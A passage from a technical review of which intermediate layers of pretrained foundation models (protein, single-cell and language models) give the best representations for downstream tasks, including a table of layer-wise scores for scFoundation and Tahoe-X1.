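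The probes' inputs may also explain part of the difference between tasks. Probes for secondary structure use the representation of each position separately, while the others use an average over the whole protein. In GB1, one of the mutated proteins, the experiments changed at most four of 56 amino acids, so averaging could obscure what the later layers compute about them. Probing the changed positions directly would show whether averaging causes the levelling off.

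### Single cells

Civale, Semeraro and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, studied two models pretrained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells: scFoundation (12 layers) and Tahoe-X1 (24 layers). They used rank correlations to compare distances between the models' representations with biological measurements, without training any probes.

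One task tested whether the representations put developing blood cells in the right order. The other tested whether they showed which genes have similar effects when suppressed in T cells, a type of immune cell. Civale and colleagues ran the second task on T cells at rest and at 8 and 48 hours after stimulation.

| Model | Task | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
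| Tahoe-X1 | Order of development | 16 of 24 | 0.763 | 0.584 |
| Tahoe-X1 | Gene effects, at rest | 1 of 24 | 0.368 | 0.311 |
| Tahoe-X1 | Gene effects, 8 hours | 4 of 24 | 0.444 | 0.437 |
| Tahoe-X1 | Gene effects, 48 hours | 23 of 24 | 0.536 | 0.535 |
| scFoundation | Order of development | 11 of 12 | 0.594 | 0.524 |
| scFoundation | Gene effects, at rest | 10 of 12 | 0.329 | 0.309 |
| scFoundation | Gene effects, 8 hours | 12 of 12 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
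| scFoundation | Gene effects, 48 hours | 6 of 12 | 0.498 | 0.478 |

The best depth for ordering cells was 60% in Tahoe-X1 on one dataset, but scFoundation peaked just before its last layer, so Civale and colleagues overstate the result when they describe this depth as stable. They also overstate how much the best depth for gene effects varies, which they describe as ranging from 0% to 96%. In stimulated cells, the scores at Tahoe-X1's best and last layers were almost equal, so small measurement errors could move the best layer a long way. An early layer of Tahoe-X1 had a clear advantage only in resting cells.

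Civale and colleagues suggest that Tahoe-X1's late layers specialise in the pretraining task. scFoundation may differ from Tahoe-X1 because, like masked autoencoders and unlike iGPT, it has a separate set of decoder blocks, which reconstruct the activity of all the genes. But Tahoe-X1 also has decoders, and the two models differ in size and pretraining data, so the decoder blocks may not be the reason.

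### A fixed depth or the match between tasks?

The 50% to 70% range in language models is consistent with a fixed best depth, which would let users skip the search, but the misalignment account also predicts a stable range for these models. The nine models have between 16 and 48 layers, but all were trained to predict the next token, and Odonnat and colleagues averaged each model's results over the same 24 tasks, so the mismatch hardly varied. An average can also peak at a stable depth even when individual tasks peak at different depths.

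Results from different tasks on the same network are more informative, and they are evidence against one depth being best for every task. In protein models, predictions of secondary structure kept improving with depth, but predictions of melting temperature did not. In language models, moving to 60% depth improved predictions of the sentiment of reviews but worsened predictions of the topics of tweets. The match between pretraining and downstream tasks explains these results better than a fixed depth does, although differences in readout and in the processing each task needs may also contribute.

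Architecture also matters because it determines which layers produce the output. A separate decoder can do this and leave the encoder's last layers useful for other tasks. Without one, some of the model's own upper layers must produce the output, and the user has to find where those layers begin. Training the same encoder with short and long decoders, then probing every layer on several tasks, would measure the effects of both the decoder and the downstream task. Decoder length should shift the best layer for all the tasks, and any remaining differences between tasks would reflect what each one requires.
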